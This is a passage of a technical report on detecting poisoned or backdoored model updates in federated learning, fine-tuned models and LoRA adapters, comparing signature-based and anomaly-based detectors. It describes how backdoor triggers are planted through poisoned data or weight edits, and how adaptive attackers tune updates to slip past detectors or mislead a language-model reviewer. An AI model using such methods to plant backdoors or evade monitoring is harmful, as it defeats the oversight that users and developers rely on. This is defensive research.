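# Anomaly-based and signature-based detection of poisoned model updates

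## What is a poisoned model update, and what do the two kinds of detector look for?

A machine-learning model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the model better at its task. A model update is a change to those weights that a defender, the person or group responsible for the model, must accept or reject. An update is poisoned if someone has manipulated its training data or the weights themselves to damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Signature-based detectors look for traits of known attacks, while anomaly-based detectors learn what clean updates look like and flag updates that differ.

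The problem exists because hardly anybody builds a model entirely in-house. Developers rely on public datasets and third-party pre-trained models, and no single organisation can practically vet them all, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research agency IARPA on its programme for detecting tampered models.

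### Three settings

In federated learning, many clients (phones, say, or hospitals) train one model without pooling their data. Training goes in rounds. The server sends out the current global model, each client trains it a little further on private data, and the server combines what comes back into the next global model, usually by a weighted average. In the notation of Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, the aim is to find weights $\varphi$ that minimise

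$$F_G(\varphi)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}\varrho_p\,F_p(\varphi),$$

where $F_p$ is the average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on client $p$'s data, and the coefficients $\varrho_p$ are non-negative and sum to one. Each client's contribution is a model update, and the server has to judge it without ever seeing the data behind it. The server does have the global models from earlier rounds and everybody else's updates from the same round. Even the other updates can drop out of view: under secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the combined result, the server cannot inspect individual contributions at all. And because honest clients hold different data, honest updates disagree with one another to begin with.

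The owner of a deployed model usually has more information. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, describe an owner who trains a version $M^0$ on fully trusted data and later fine-tunes it (continues its training) on new data that nobody has had time to inspect in full. The new data might come from user feedback or an automated collection pipeline. The resulting checkpoint (a saved version of the model), $M^1$, is the update to be checked. The owner can compare $M^1$ with $M^0$ and run both on a clean test set. The owner can also repeat the fine-tuning with clean data to measure how much a harmless update changes the model. But the owner doesn't know which new examples are bad, if any, or what an attacker would have wanted them to achieve.

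Someone who downloads a LoRA adapter has much less. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the base model frozen and adds a small set of weight changes on top. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter holds two thin matrices, $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times k$), and the layer computes

$$y = W_0x + BAx.$$

With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 16$, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter about 131,000, so adapters are easy to make and share. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face, a large public hub for models, had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024. Its defender has the adapter's weights but not the training data, training settings, trigger or task. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the defender never runs the model,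 since a hub cannot test thousands of adapters when nobody knows which input would expose a bad one. A hub's defender can download other people's adapters for comparison, but has no guarantee that they are clean.

Adapters make the defender's job easier in one respect, because the product $BA$ is by construction the difference from the base model, so the update arrives already isolated. Reese and colleagues found that poisoned models were significantly easier to detect when all the models in a test were fine-tuned from one source model, because a detector could then examine each model's difference from the source. Models that start from random weights end up far apart whether or not anyone has poisoned them.

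### Damage and backdoors

Some poisoning just makes the model worse. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) calls attacks untargeted if they aim to degrade overall performance or make training fail. Raj P V and colleagues' classification includes attacks that lower performance on one chosen task without affecting the rest. Both kinds reduce accuracy, which a defender can see with clean test data covering the affected task.

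A backdoor need not move accuracy at all. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which may be a patch of pixels, a word or some subtler feature. (Many authors call the same thing a Trojan.) If $f$ is the poisoned model, then

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the normal output} & \text{if } x \text{ does not contain the trigger,}\\ \text{the attacker's output} & \text{if it does.}\end{cases}$$

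The way training installs a backdoor explains why an ordinary accuracy test misses it. In the account that Pasini and colleagues give, the attacker adds $m$ triggered examples $x'_j$, all carrying the attacker's label $\tau$, to $n$ clean examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(M(x_i),y_i)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}(M(x'_j),\tau).$$

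The sum on the left is the objective an honest developer would have used, so training still pushes the model towards correct answers on clean inputs. A clean test set, however large, measures success only on this sum, not the one on the right, because its inputs do not contain the trigger.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 mislabelled images bearing a small mark to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. The added images equalled 5% of one class and about 0.5% of the whole training set. The resulting classifiers scored 92–93% on the ordinary test set, the same as a classifier trained without poisoned data, and assigned close to 90% of the marked test images to the class the attacker had picked. In one example, the mark is a single grey pixel near the corner of a picture of a plane.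 For models that process program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for every attack configuration tested, even with 1% of the training data poisoned, and warns that developers who compare models by their accuracy on clean data could be misled into preferring the poisoned one.

The hidden behaviour can be more complex than a wrong label. In one test, the evaluators in Reese and colleagues' programme poisoned a language model so that, when the trigger appeared, it answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product. The model also produced advertisements that were fitted to the question and were not in its training data. A backdoor can also be inserted without poisoned data. The same report reviews methods that edit a language model's weights directly and often reach success rates near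 100% with a negligible loss of ordinary performance.

Models also learn shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans. An update with such a weakness is not poisoned, because nobody manipulated it. But a detector that examines only the model may be unable to distinguish it from a poisoned update, since the model doesn't show whether the weakness was intended.

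### Two kinds of detector, and where they come from

The distinction between the two kinds of detector predates the problem of poisoned model updates and comes from computer intrusion detection, the search for break-ins and misuse in computers and networks. Many intrusion detection systems of both kinds grew out of a general model that Dorothy Denning published in 1987. By 2000, the field had settled on two basic approaches, misuse detection and anomaly detection, both in use since the 1980s (Jones and Sielken, *Computer System Intrusion Detection*). Misuse detection, which corresponds to signature-based detection in this report, matches activity against patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detection compares activity with a profile of normal use.

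*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) gives the example of a computer log that contains a buffer overflow, then a remote login, then a file transfer, which is the trace of a typical web-based attack followed by data theft. A signature-based detector would flag this sequence if it had the sequence on file. An anomaly detector could flag it without any record of such an attack, because the three events, though unremarkable elsewhere in the log, do not normally occur together in that order.

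The clearest way to distinguish the two kinds of detector for model updates is by what the defender fits them to. A signature-based detector is fitted to examples or descriptions of known attacks. Typically the defender labels a set of updates as clean or poisoned and trains a classifier to tell them apart. This requires someone to have made or caught poisoned updates beforehand, or at least to know what they look like. An anomaly-based detector is fitted only to clean or presumed-clean updates. It assesses a new update by how far the update lies from a reference made up of those clean updates or the training runs that produced them. It needs no known attacks, but the reference must be varied enough to cover what honest updates do. Chandola and colleagues regard both requirements as hard to meet, because labelled anomalies rarely cover every type and it is very difficult to define a normal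 region that includes every normal behaviour.

The qualifier "presumed-clean" matters most in federated learning, because a server seldom has updates that it knows to be clean. It may instead treat most of the current round's updates as normal and look for clients whose updates differ from them. This works only if honest clients greatly outnumber malicious ones. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* defends anomaly-based detection on the ground that a server cannot accurately predict malicious updates in advance, which is the main argument for the approach in any setting.

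### Misleading names

Names in this literature are a poor guide to which kind of detector one is reading about. The best-known offender is the "spectral signature" of Tran and colleagues, which is an outlier test. For each class, the method takes the network's internal representation $R(x_i)$ of every training example, subtracts the class mean $\bar{R}$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the examples vary most. Each example then gets the score

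$$s_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the method removes the examples with the highest scores. No example of an attack goes into the fitting. The "signature" is a trace that the authors found in all the backdoor attacks they knew of, so knowledge of attacks did guide the choice of what to measure, but the test itself only asks which examples stick out from their class. (It also judges training examples and not updates, so it is of no use to someone who has only an adapter.)

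Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use "signature" in yet another sense, to mean a list of 20 numbers that summarises an adapter's weights. Both clean and poisoned adapters have one. Their detector is signature-based in this report's sense because they trained it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, not because it uses these lists.

The word "anomaly" causes the opposite confusion. Chandola and colleagues list three modes of anomaly detection according to the labels available: supervised (labelled normal and anomalous examples), semisupervised (labelled normal examples only) and unsupervised (no labels). A supervised anomaly detector is trained on examples of attacks, so it is signature-based under the definition above. Chandola and colleagues set this mode aside because it is similar to building an ordinary predictive model. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*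 (2023) uses the heading "anomaly detection" for a group of supervised methods that compare an update with "clean" or "dirty" parameters. Comparison with clean parameters is anomaly-based, but comparison with dirty ones is signature-based. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis as a search for statistical anomalies, though most of the methods they cover are classifiers trained on labelled clean and poisoned models.

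A few methods have features of both families. One team in the same programme started from a description of a particular attack, in which a trigger sends every input to one class and the final layer's weights for that class tend to add up to an unusually large sum. The team then applied a standard outlier test to those sums within a single network. Where labelled networks were available, the team could use them to set the cut-off. The method combines a signature-like description with an anomaly-like test, so it seems pointless to force it into either family.

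### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Detectors of both kinds usually output a score, with higher values meaning more suspicious, and the defender flags every update whose score reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a detector examines 1,100 updates, of which 100 are poisoned (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned updates | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean updates | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

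The true positive rate is the share of poisoned updates that are flagged, here 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean updates that are flagged, here 20/1,000, or 2%. The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how rare attacks are. Raising the threshold lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged. For example, it might reduce false alarms from 20 to 2 but also reduce the number of poisoned updates caught from 90 to 70.

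Since each threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned update scores higher than a random clean one. The table's updates form 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs, and with an AUC of 0.98 the poisoned update would score higher in 98,000 of them. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Reese and colleagues report that one weight-based classifier had an AUC of 0.90 on question-answering models without the source model, and 0.97 after subtracting the source model's weights. On one set of object-detection models, the same classifier was close to chance both without the source model (0.55) and with the subtraction (0.52).

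The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, but its organisers switched to AUC after teams spent much of their effort adjusting their stated probabilities. However, a defender needs a threshold for accepting or rejecting each update, and AUC does not provide one. The two kinds of detector differ in how they can set this threshold. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could place theirs in the gap between the highest-scoring clean adapter and the lowest-scoring poisoned one in a validation set. Where no such gap exists, their rule picks the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Both rules need poisoned examples. With only a clean reference, a defender can choose a tolerable false positive rate but must accept whatever true positive rate results.

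Small test sets limit what these figures can establish. The same team reports no errors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three base models. Zero false alarms on 50 clean adapters is an excellent result, but for any one base model, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, so it describes the poisoned model and not the detector. Both numbers matter when someone claims to have evaded a detector. If an attacker gets an update past the detector by weakening the backdoor until it works on 5% of triggered inputs, the detector has arguably done its job.

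### What the attacker may know

An adaptive attacker knows some or all of how the detector works and shapes the update to pass it. Chandola and colleagues list malicious adversaries who adapt to make their actions appear normal among the basic difficulties of anomaly detection in general. Signature-based detectors have the same problem, since an attacker who knows which traits a classifier relies on can try to avoid them.

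Raj P V and colleagues grade an attacker's knowledge as null, partial or complete. Applied to a detector, null knowledge means that the attacker knows nothing about it and can pass it only by luck. An attacker with partial knowledge might know the method, or which features of the weights it uses, but not the clean reference or the fitted parameters. An attacker with complete knowledge knows the method, features, clean reference, fitted parameters and threshold, and can score a candidate update privately before submitting it.

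An attacker who knows the model does not necessarily know the detector, and the two kinds of knowledge are easy to confuse when reading a paper's threat model. The attacker in Tran and colleagues has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but is not described as knowing the defence. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state that they assume a non-adaptive attacker, so their perfect scores don't show how well the detector works against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. Sun and colleagues did test their detector against five adaptive attacks, ranging from random noise to established techniques for fooling classifiers.

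The setting also affects how much an attacker can learn. A malicious client in federated learning receives the new global model after every round, and Raj P V and colleagues point out that an attacker who starts with limited knowledge can gain complete knowledge over many rounds. Someone who uploads an adapter to a hub gets no such feedback and can't control what defenders do with the adapter once it is public. But they can spend as long as they like preparing it, and if the detector's code is public, they can test the adapter against it before uploading.

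## How does a signature-based detector recognise a known attack?

Most signature-based detectors acquire their knowledge of attacks from examples, and the defender nearly always has to make the examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of threats to AI agents, found no publicly documented case in which forensic work had confirmed a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. So there is no library of captured specimens like the ones antivirus companies keep. The defender plays the attacker instead:

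1. Train many updates, some on clean data and some with published attacks, and label each one.
2. Turn every update into a list of numbers of fixed length (its features).
3. Train a classifier on the labelled lists to give poisoned updates high scores and clean ones low scores.
4. Set a threshold, using labelled updates that the classifier has not seen.

The defender can then score a new update without knowing its trigger. However, the classifier will use any difference between the poisoned and clean updates, including differences unrelated to backdoors. If the defender trained all the poisoned updates for longer, a classifier that only measured how far the weights had moved could score very well on a test set made in the same way.

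This method goes back to meta neural Trojan detection (MNTD), which Xu, Wang and colleagues presented in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). They trained clean and poisoned "shadow models", ran the same ten queries on each, and trained a classifier on the outputs. MNTD reached an average AUC of 97%, although the shadow models had only 2% as much training data as the models under test.

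### Twenty numbers per adapter

MNTD uses only a model's outputs, whereas a defender who has an adapter can use its weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute 20 numbers for each adapter from its updates to four weight matrices in the language model's 21st layer. All four matrices belong to attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier words as it processes the current one. The query and key projections (q and k) determine which words to draw on, the value projection (v) determines what to take from them, and the output projection (o) determines how to pass the result on. The adapter supplies an update $\Delta W = BA$ for each projection, and the detector computes five statistics of that matrix.

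Four of the five statistics come from the adapter's singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the strengths of these pieces, and an adapter of rank $r$ has at most $r$ singular values above zero. Piece $j$'s share of the total strength is $\pi_j = \sigma_j/(\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_r)$. The right-hand columns below show how well each statistic alone separates clean from poisoned adapters in three families of language model, measured as an AUC averaged over the four projections.

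| Statistic | Formula | What it measures | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | $\sigma_1$ | strength of the strongest piece | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$ | overall size of the update | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | $\pi_1$ | share held by the strongest piece | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$ | how evenly the pieces share the strength | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
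| Kurtosis | of the entries of $\Delta W$ | whether a few entries dwarf the rest | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Concentration and entropy are easy to compute by hand. Take an adapter of rank 2 whose update has singular values 4 and 1. The total is 5, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and

$$\pi_1 = \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.8,\qquad -(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50.$$

If the singular values are 2.5 and 2.5, the total is the same but the shares are equal, so concentration falls to 0.5 and entropy rises to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The (4, 1) update puts most of its strength into one direction. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect roughly this pattern from a backdoor, because a rule that ties one trigger to one response is simple and can dominate the update.

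With only two singular values, concentration and entropy determine each other, so one of them is redundant. At higher ranks, the same concentration can occur with different entropies. For example, shares of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same concentration but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95. The adapters in the main experiment have rank 16, where entropy can be as high as $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$.

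The two weakest statistics in the table, the largest singular value and the norm, are the ones that depend on scale. Multiplying a whole adapter by ten would multiply both by ten and leave the other three statistics unchanged. Size alone is therefore a poor sign of poisoning here, and the useful information is mostly in the update's shape. The best statistic differs from family to family, and a value that suggests poisoning in one family may suggest a clean adapter in another. For this reason, the table ignores whether poisoned adapters score higher or lower than clean ones. A handwritten rule such as "flag any adapter with low entropy" would be fragile.

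The detector leaves the weighting to logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is. It rescales each of the 20 features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a value $z_i$, and computes the score

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1z_1 + \dots + w_{20}z_{20})}}.$$

Training sets the 20 weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. As an invented example, suppose that $b=-2$ and that the entropy of the value projection has a weight of $-1.5$. An adapter that is average in every respect scores 0.12. If only its value-projection entropy differs, lying two standard deviations below the mean, it scores 0.73.

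Each model family's calibration set contains 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. A random four-fifths of them are used for training and the rest for setting the threshold. The threshold is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score, so if those scores were 0.30 and 0.70, it would be 0.40.

The detector classified 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters per family with 100% accuracy, but the attacks in the test were the same as those in the calibration set. Both sets contain the same two trigger types, a rare token ("cf") and an ordinary-looking phrase ("Important update:"), at poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5% of the training data. The score therefore shows that the detector, once calibrated on 50 examples of each attack, can recognise further examples of it. The experiment doesn't test whether it would detect a third type of trigger. The clean test adapters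 also all come from four of the eight datasets used for the clean calibration adapters. The paper breaks down the clean adapters by dataset but the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate, so it's hard to rule out that a difference in training data helped the classifier.

There is some direct evidence that the backdoor leaves a real trace for the classifier to detect. In the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest piece of the output projection's update, listed the 20 words or word fragments that it promotes most, and looked for the attacker's payload, some form of the word "HACK". It never appeared in clean adapters, which they recorded as rank 21. Its average rank was 4.75 at 5% poisoning, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%, the last barely distinguishable from clean. The detector still caught every test adapter, so at low poisoning rates it must rely on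 something harder to read than the payload itself.

The trace is also clearer in some layers than in others. On a composite 0-to-1 measure of how separable clean and poisoned adapters are, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. Model families differ from each other more than clean adapters differ from poisoned ones, so each family needs its own labelled set and detector.

### A billion weights per adapter

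Choosing 20 statistics requires deciding in advance what a backdoor looks like in the weights. PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues' detector, avoids this by giving the classifier the raw weights. It multiplies out $BA$ for the query and value projections in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the stack contains 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the matrices, compresses the stack, and ordinary network layers then classify it as backdoored or clean.

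Multiplying out the product $BA$ lets one classifier accept adapters of any rank, because $BA$ has the same shape whatever the rank. Changing the base model usually changes the dimensions, and then the defender has to train a new classifier.

Accuracy depends heavily on the compression method. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring weights, accuracy on one dataset fell from 98% to 50%, the level of chance. Keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood instead gave 89%. The trace apparently lies in fine detail that averaging destroys.

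A classifier of this size needs many examples, so Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Most settings have 250 clean adapters and 250 backdoored ones, with 80% used for training and 20% for testing. The triggers range from rare words and fixed sentences to a grammatical template and a biblical style of writing. The last two have no particular word for a defender to search for. The collection covers several tasks, seven language models of different designs, and five ways of training adapters, of which LoRA is the best known.

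When the classifier was tested on attacks it had seen in training, its average accuracy ranged from 98.3% to 100% across eleven combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, and the AUC never fell below 0.984. The detector did about as well on the six other language models, each of which had its own classifier. When a classifier was trained on one attack and tested on another, accuracy often dropped to chance.

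PEFTGuard can work with fewer examples than PADBench contains. With 100 training adapters, half of them poisoned, and 40 more for validation, it reached 97% accuracy and an AUC of 0.995 on one instruction-following dataset. With 200 training adapters, it made no errors. A hub could perhaps cover a new base model against one known attack with a few hundred training runs, but it would have to repeat the process for every other attack it wanted to detect.

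The backdoored adapters in PADBench made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank during training, had an average attack success rate of only 11%, so the trigger usually did nothing. A classifier trained on such adapters still told them from clean ones with 100% accuracy. It must be responding to what poisoned training leaves in the weights, whether or not the backdoor works. Sun and colleagues wanted this because, they argue, even a backdoor that seldom fires can produce harmful text.

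PEFTGuard was also more accurate than MNTD, an older method, on the same adapters. For sentiment classification with RoBERTa, a small language model, MNTD's accuracy was 88% and PEFTGuard's was 99%. On an instruction-following task, where the model writes free text, MNTD's accuracy was 51% and PEFTGuard's was 100%. In this comparison, MNTD used the model's internal responses to a set of queries, and the backdoor may not affect those responses if the queries lack the trigger. PEFTGuard examines the weights, which contain the backdoor whether or not the trigger is present.

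### A federated server that makes its own attacks

In federated learning, the server can follow the same procedure. *Enhancing Robustness in Federated Learning by Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Quan, Lee and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the server has its own set of images, equal to 5% of the full training data. The server stamps triggers on copies of these images and trains local models on the clean and stamped versions, which produces updates labelled as clean or malicious. It then trains a small neural network to tell them apart, using the weights of one randomly chosen layer as input. In each round, the server discards any client's update that the network classifies as malicious and averages the rest. Despite the paper's title, this is a signature-based detector, because its training set contains attacks.

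The experiments ran for 100 rounds with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Detection AUC was up to 99.0%. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at about 99% throughout, even though the honest updates kept changing as the global model trained. The backdoor largely failed, with an attack success rate of 10–12% on three ten-class image datasets, about what random guessing would give.

Unlike Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, this team varied the trigger between training and testing. The server trained on a random watermark patch, while the attackers altered the corners of the image. On handwritten digits, the team tried every pairing of three trigger patterns. The AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 when the server had trained on the attackers' pattern and 0.96 to 0.98 when it had not. This is encouraging, but the three patterns belong to one family of attack, since all are fixed marks on an image, inserted by the same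 kind of poisoned training.

Because this defence judges each update separately, it does not require honest clients to be in the majority. It stopped the backdoor even when more than 30% of clients were malicious, which none of the six earlier defences in the comparison did. However, it requires the server to hold a representative 5% of the clients' data. This would be unusual, since federated learning exists largely because the data has to stay with the clients. The server also has to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

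### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender can also work without labelled updates by starting from a description of what a trigger does. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is the classic example for image classifiers. Most pictures must be changed a lot before a clean model will classify them as, say, a stop sign. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger, a small patch, moves any picture into the attacker's class. A class is therefore suspect if an unusually small change is enough to move any picture into it.

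To measure this, the method searches for the smallest patch that works for each class in turn. A patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$ (the colours) and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how far the pattern replaces the original. Applied to an image $x$, it gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a class $y_t$, the method then solves

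$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ assigns the patched images to $y_t$, and $\lVert m\rVert_1$, the sum of the mask's values, is small when the patch covers little of the image. The method adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images while staying as small as possible. Because pixel values vary continuously, gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can do the search.

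The detector then checks the patch sizes, one per class, for outliers. Suppose a model has seven classes with patch sizes 12, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95 (invented numbers). The median is 80. The distances from it are 68, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, and the median of those distances is 10. Multiplying that 10 by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The anomaly index is a patch's distance from the median divided by this figure, so the smallest patch has an index of 68/14.8, or about 4.6. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

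The test was run on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, on tasks that included recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The test was somewhat less precise at finding the exact class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right class and 23 others that were not targets. The reconstructed patch often resembled the true trigger, but not always. In one model the attacker's trigger had a mask of size 3,481, and the search found a patch of size 311 in a different place that activated the same backdoor.

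This method combines signature-based and anomaly-based detection. Its search uses a signature that describes an assumed form of trigger, a small patch that works on nearly any image and always leads to the same class. To decide whether a model is poisoned, the method uses an anomaly test that compares a class with the model's other classes. Fitting requires neither poisoned models nor a reference set of other, clean updates.

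Each half of the method fails in its own set of cases. Xu and colleagues point out that the assumption of a single target class fails for an "all-to-all" attack, in which every class is a target. For instance, the trigger might turn each digit into the next one up. They also list large triggers and two-class models as cases that the method can't handle. A large trigger doesn't fit the description, and two classes are too few for one to stand out as suspicious.

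### Scanners for language models

The search does not transfer easily to text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, note that words are discrete, so a candidate trigger cannot be improved gradually, and that there are about $30{,}000^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens (words or word fragments), or 27 trillion for three tokens. The attacker's target is also harder to find. An image classifier has a short list of classes to try, but Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observe that the number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with their length.

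Ordinary words can also behave much like triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) examines a sentiment classifier that rates any text as positive when it contains the planted trigger "Tell me seriously". The paper ranks three-word candidates by a simple margin score, which measures how strongly they push the model towards a class. The true trigger ranked 1,892nd, behind candidates containing words such as "beautifully" and "wunderbar", which legitimately push any sentiment classifier towards "positive". The most extreme score was −0.999 in the backdoored model and −0.997 in a clean one, so the score could not be used to tell the two models apart either.

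A scanner therefore needs a way to narrow the search. The best-documented recent method is Microsoft's, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which targets backdoored language models, also called "sleeper agents". It works because language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), prompting a model with only the special markers that structure a chat can induce it to output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

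The scanner collects this leaked text, extracts recurring fragments and tests each as a possible trigger. It scores them on traits that the team observed in backdoored models. One is that the model's attention to the trigger is nearly independent of the rest of the prompt. Another is that the output becomes far less random. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but with the trigger added the model gives the attacker's fixed response almost every time. Part of a trigger, or a corrupted version, often works too, so the scanner can succeed without finding the exact string. It returns a ranked list of candidate triggers. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no further training and no gradients.

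Microsoft tested the method on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some fine-tuned with LoRA. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result for a method that learns without labelled updates, but 13 clean models is a very small sample. A detector with a 20% false positive rate would still raise no false alarms in about one in 18 such tests.

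The scanner looks for a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed response, and it works less well the more a backdoor differs from that pattern. Microsoft says that triggers leading to varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a backdoor triggered by a topic and tone, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covers only the extraction step and a single backdoor, but the later steps need leaked examples to score.

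A defender who only has to accept or reject an update does not need to identify the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) tests detection methods on a benchmark of several kinds of attack and finds that some can flag poisoned models, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also treats naming the trigger as the hard problem and detection as an easier by-product. Its method is another hybrid because its statistic is designed to pick out a trigger from the weight changes, while its threshold is the highest value produced by a separate group of clean models. The method flagged every backdoored model in the paper, but it also flagged two of six clean models when the learning rate changed. Rescaling each update to a standard size eliminated these false positives.

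The description of an attack can be in plain English. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewer reads a written brief and a one-page summary of an update's weight change, then decides whether to flag the update. The backdoors in the main test replaced one internet host with another. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%), and in all 40 cases its first finding described the change correctly. When the researchers removed the rows of the summary that showed the replacement, it flagged none of the 47. When they removed the same number of other rows instead, it flagged 41. When they left the summary unchanged but edited the brief to say that the replacement was intended, it flagged only one.

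## How does an anomaly-based detector learn what clean training looks like?

The defender builds an anomaly-based detector by updating the model with clean data many times and recording how much each update changes it, rather than by simulating attacks, as they would for a signature-based detector. The owner of a maintained model is well placed to make these clean updates because they have a trusted earlier version, the clean data that produced it and the training code. A real update then looks suspicious if it changes the model in a way that the clean updates did not.

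MIST (Model Incremental Spectra Tracking), Pasini and colleagues' detector for image classifiers, follows this plan. It assumes nothing about what a trigger looks like.

### Practice updates

The defender starts from the trusted training set and repeats these steps:

1. Split the set into two equal halves.
2. Train a new model, $G_0$, from scratch on one half.
3. Fine-tune $G_0$ on the other half to get $G_1$.
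4. For each class, measure how much the model's internal activity changed between $G_0$ and $G_1$.

Pasini and colleagues ran the steps 15 times for each dataset, so the detector can't check anything until 15 full training runs and 15 fine-tunes are done.

Measuring the change neuron by neuron would mostly capture chance differences between training runs, because two models with the same design, training data and accuracy can differ a great deal in what any single neuron does. The distribution of values across a whole layer is more stable. MIST therefore runs a clean test set through the model and, for each class, takes the images that the model assigns to that class. It collects their pre-activations (the numbers that neurons compute before the network applies its non-linear function) in the last convolutional layer, rescales them to lie between −1 and 1, and sorts them into bins. The shares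 of values in the bins form a histogram, which Pasini and colleagues call a spectrum. This spectrum is unrelated to singular values and to the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues.

As an invented example, suppose the histogram for one class has four bins and changes from (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10) in $G_0$ to (0.15, 0.35, 0.45, 0.05) in $G_1$. Every bin changes by 0.05, so the Euclidean distance between the histograms is $\sqrt{4\times 0.05^2}=0.10$. Each practice update gives one such distance per class, so 15 practice updates on a ten-class task give a table with 15 rows and ten columns. This table is the clean reference.

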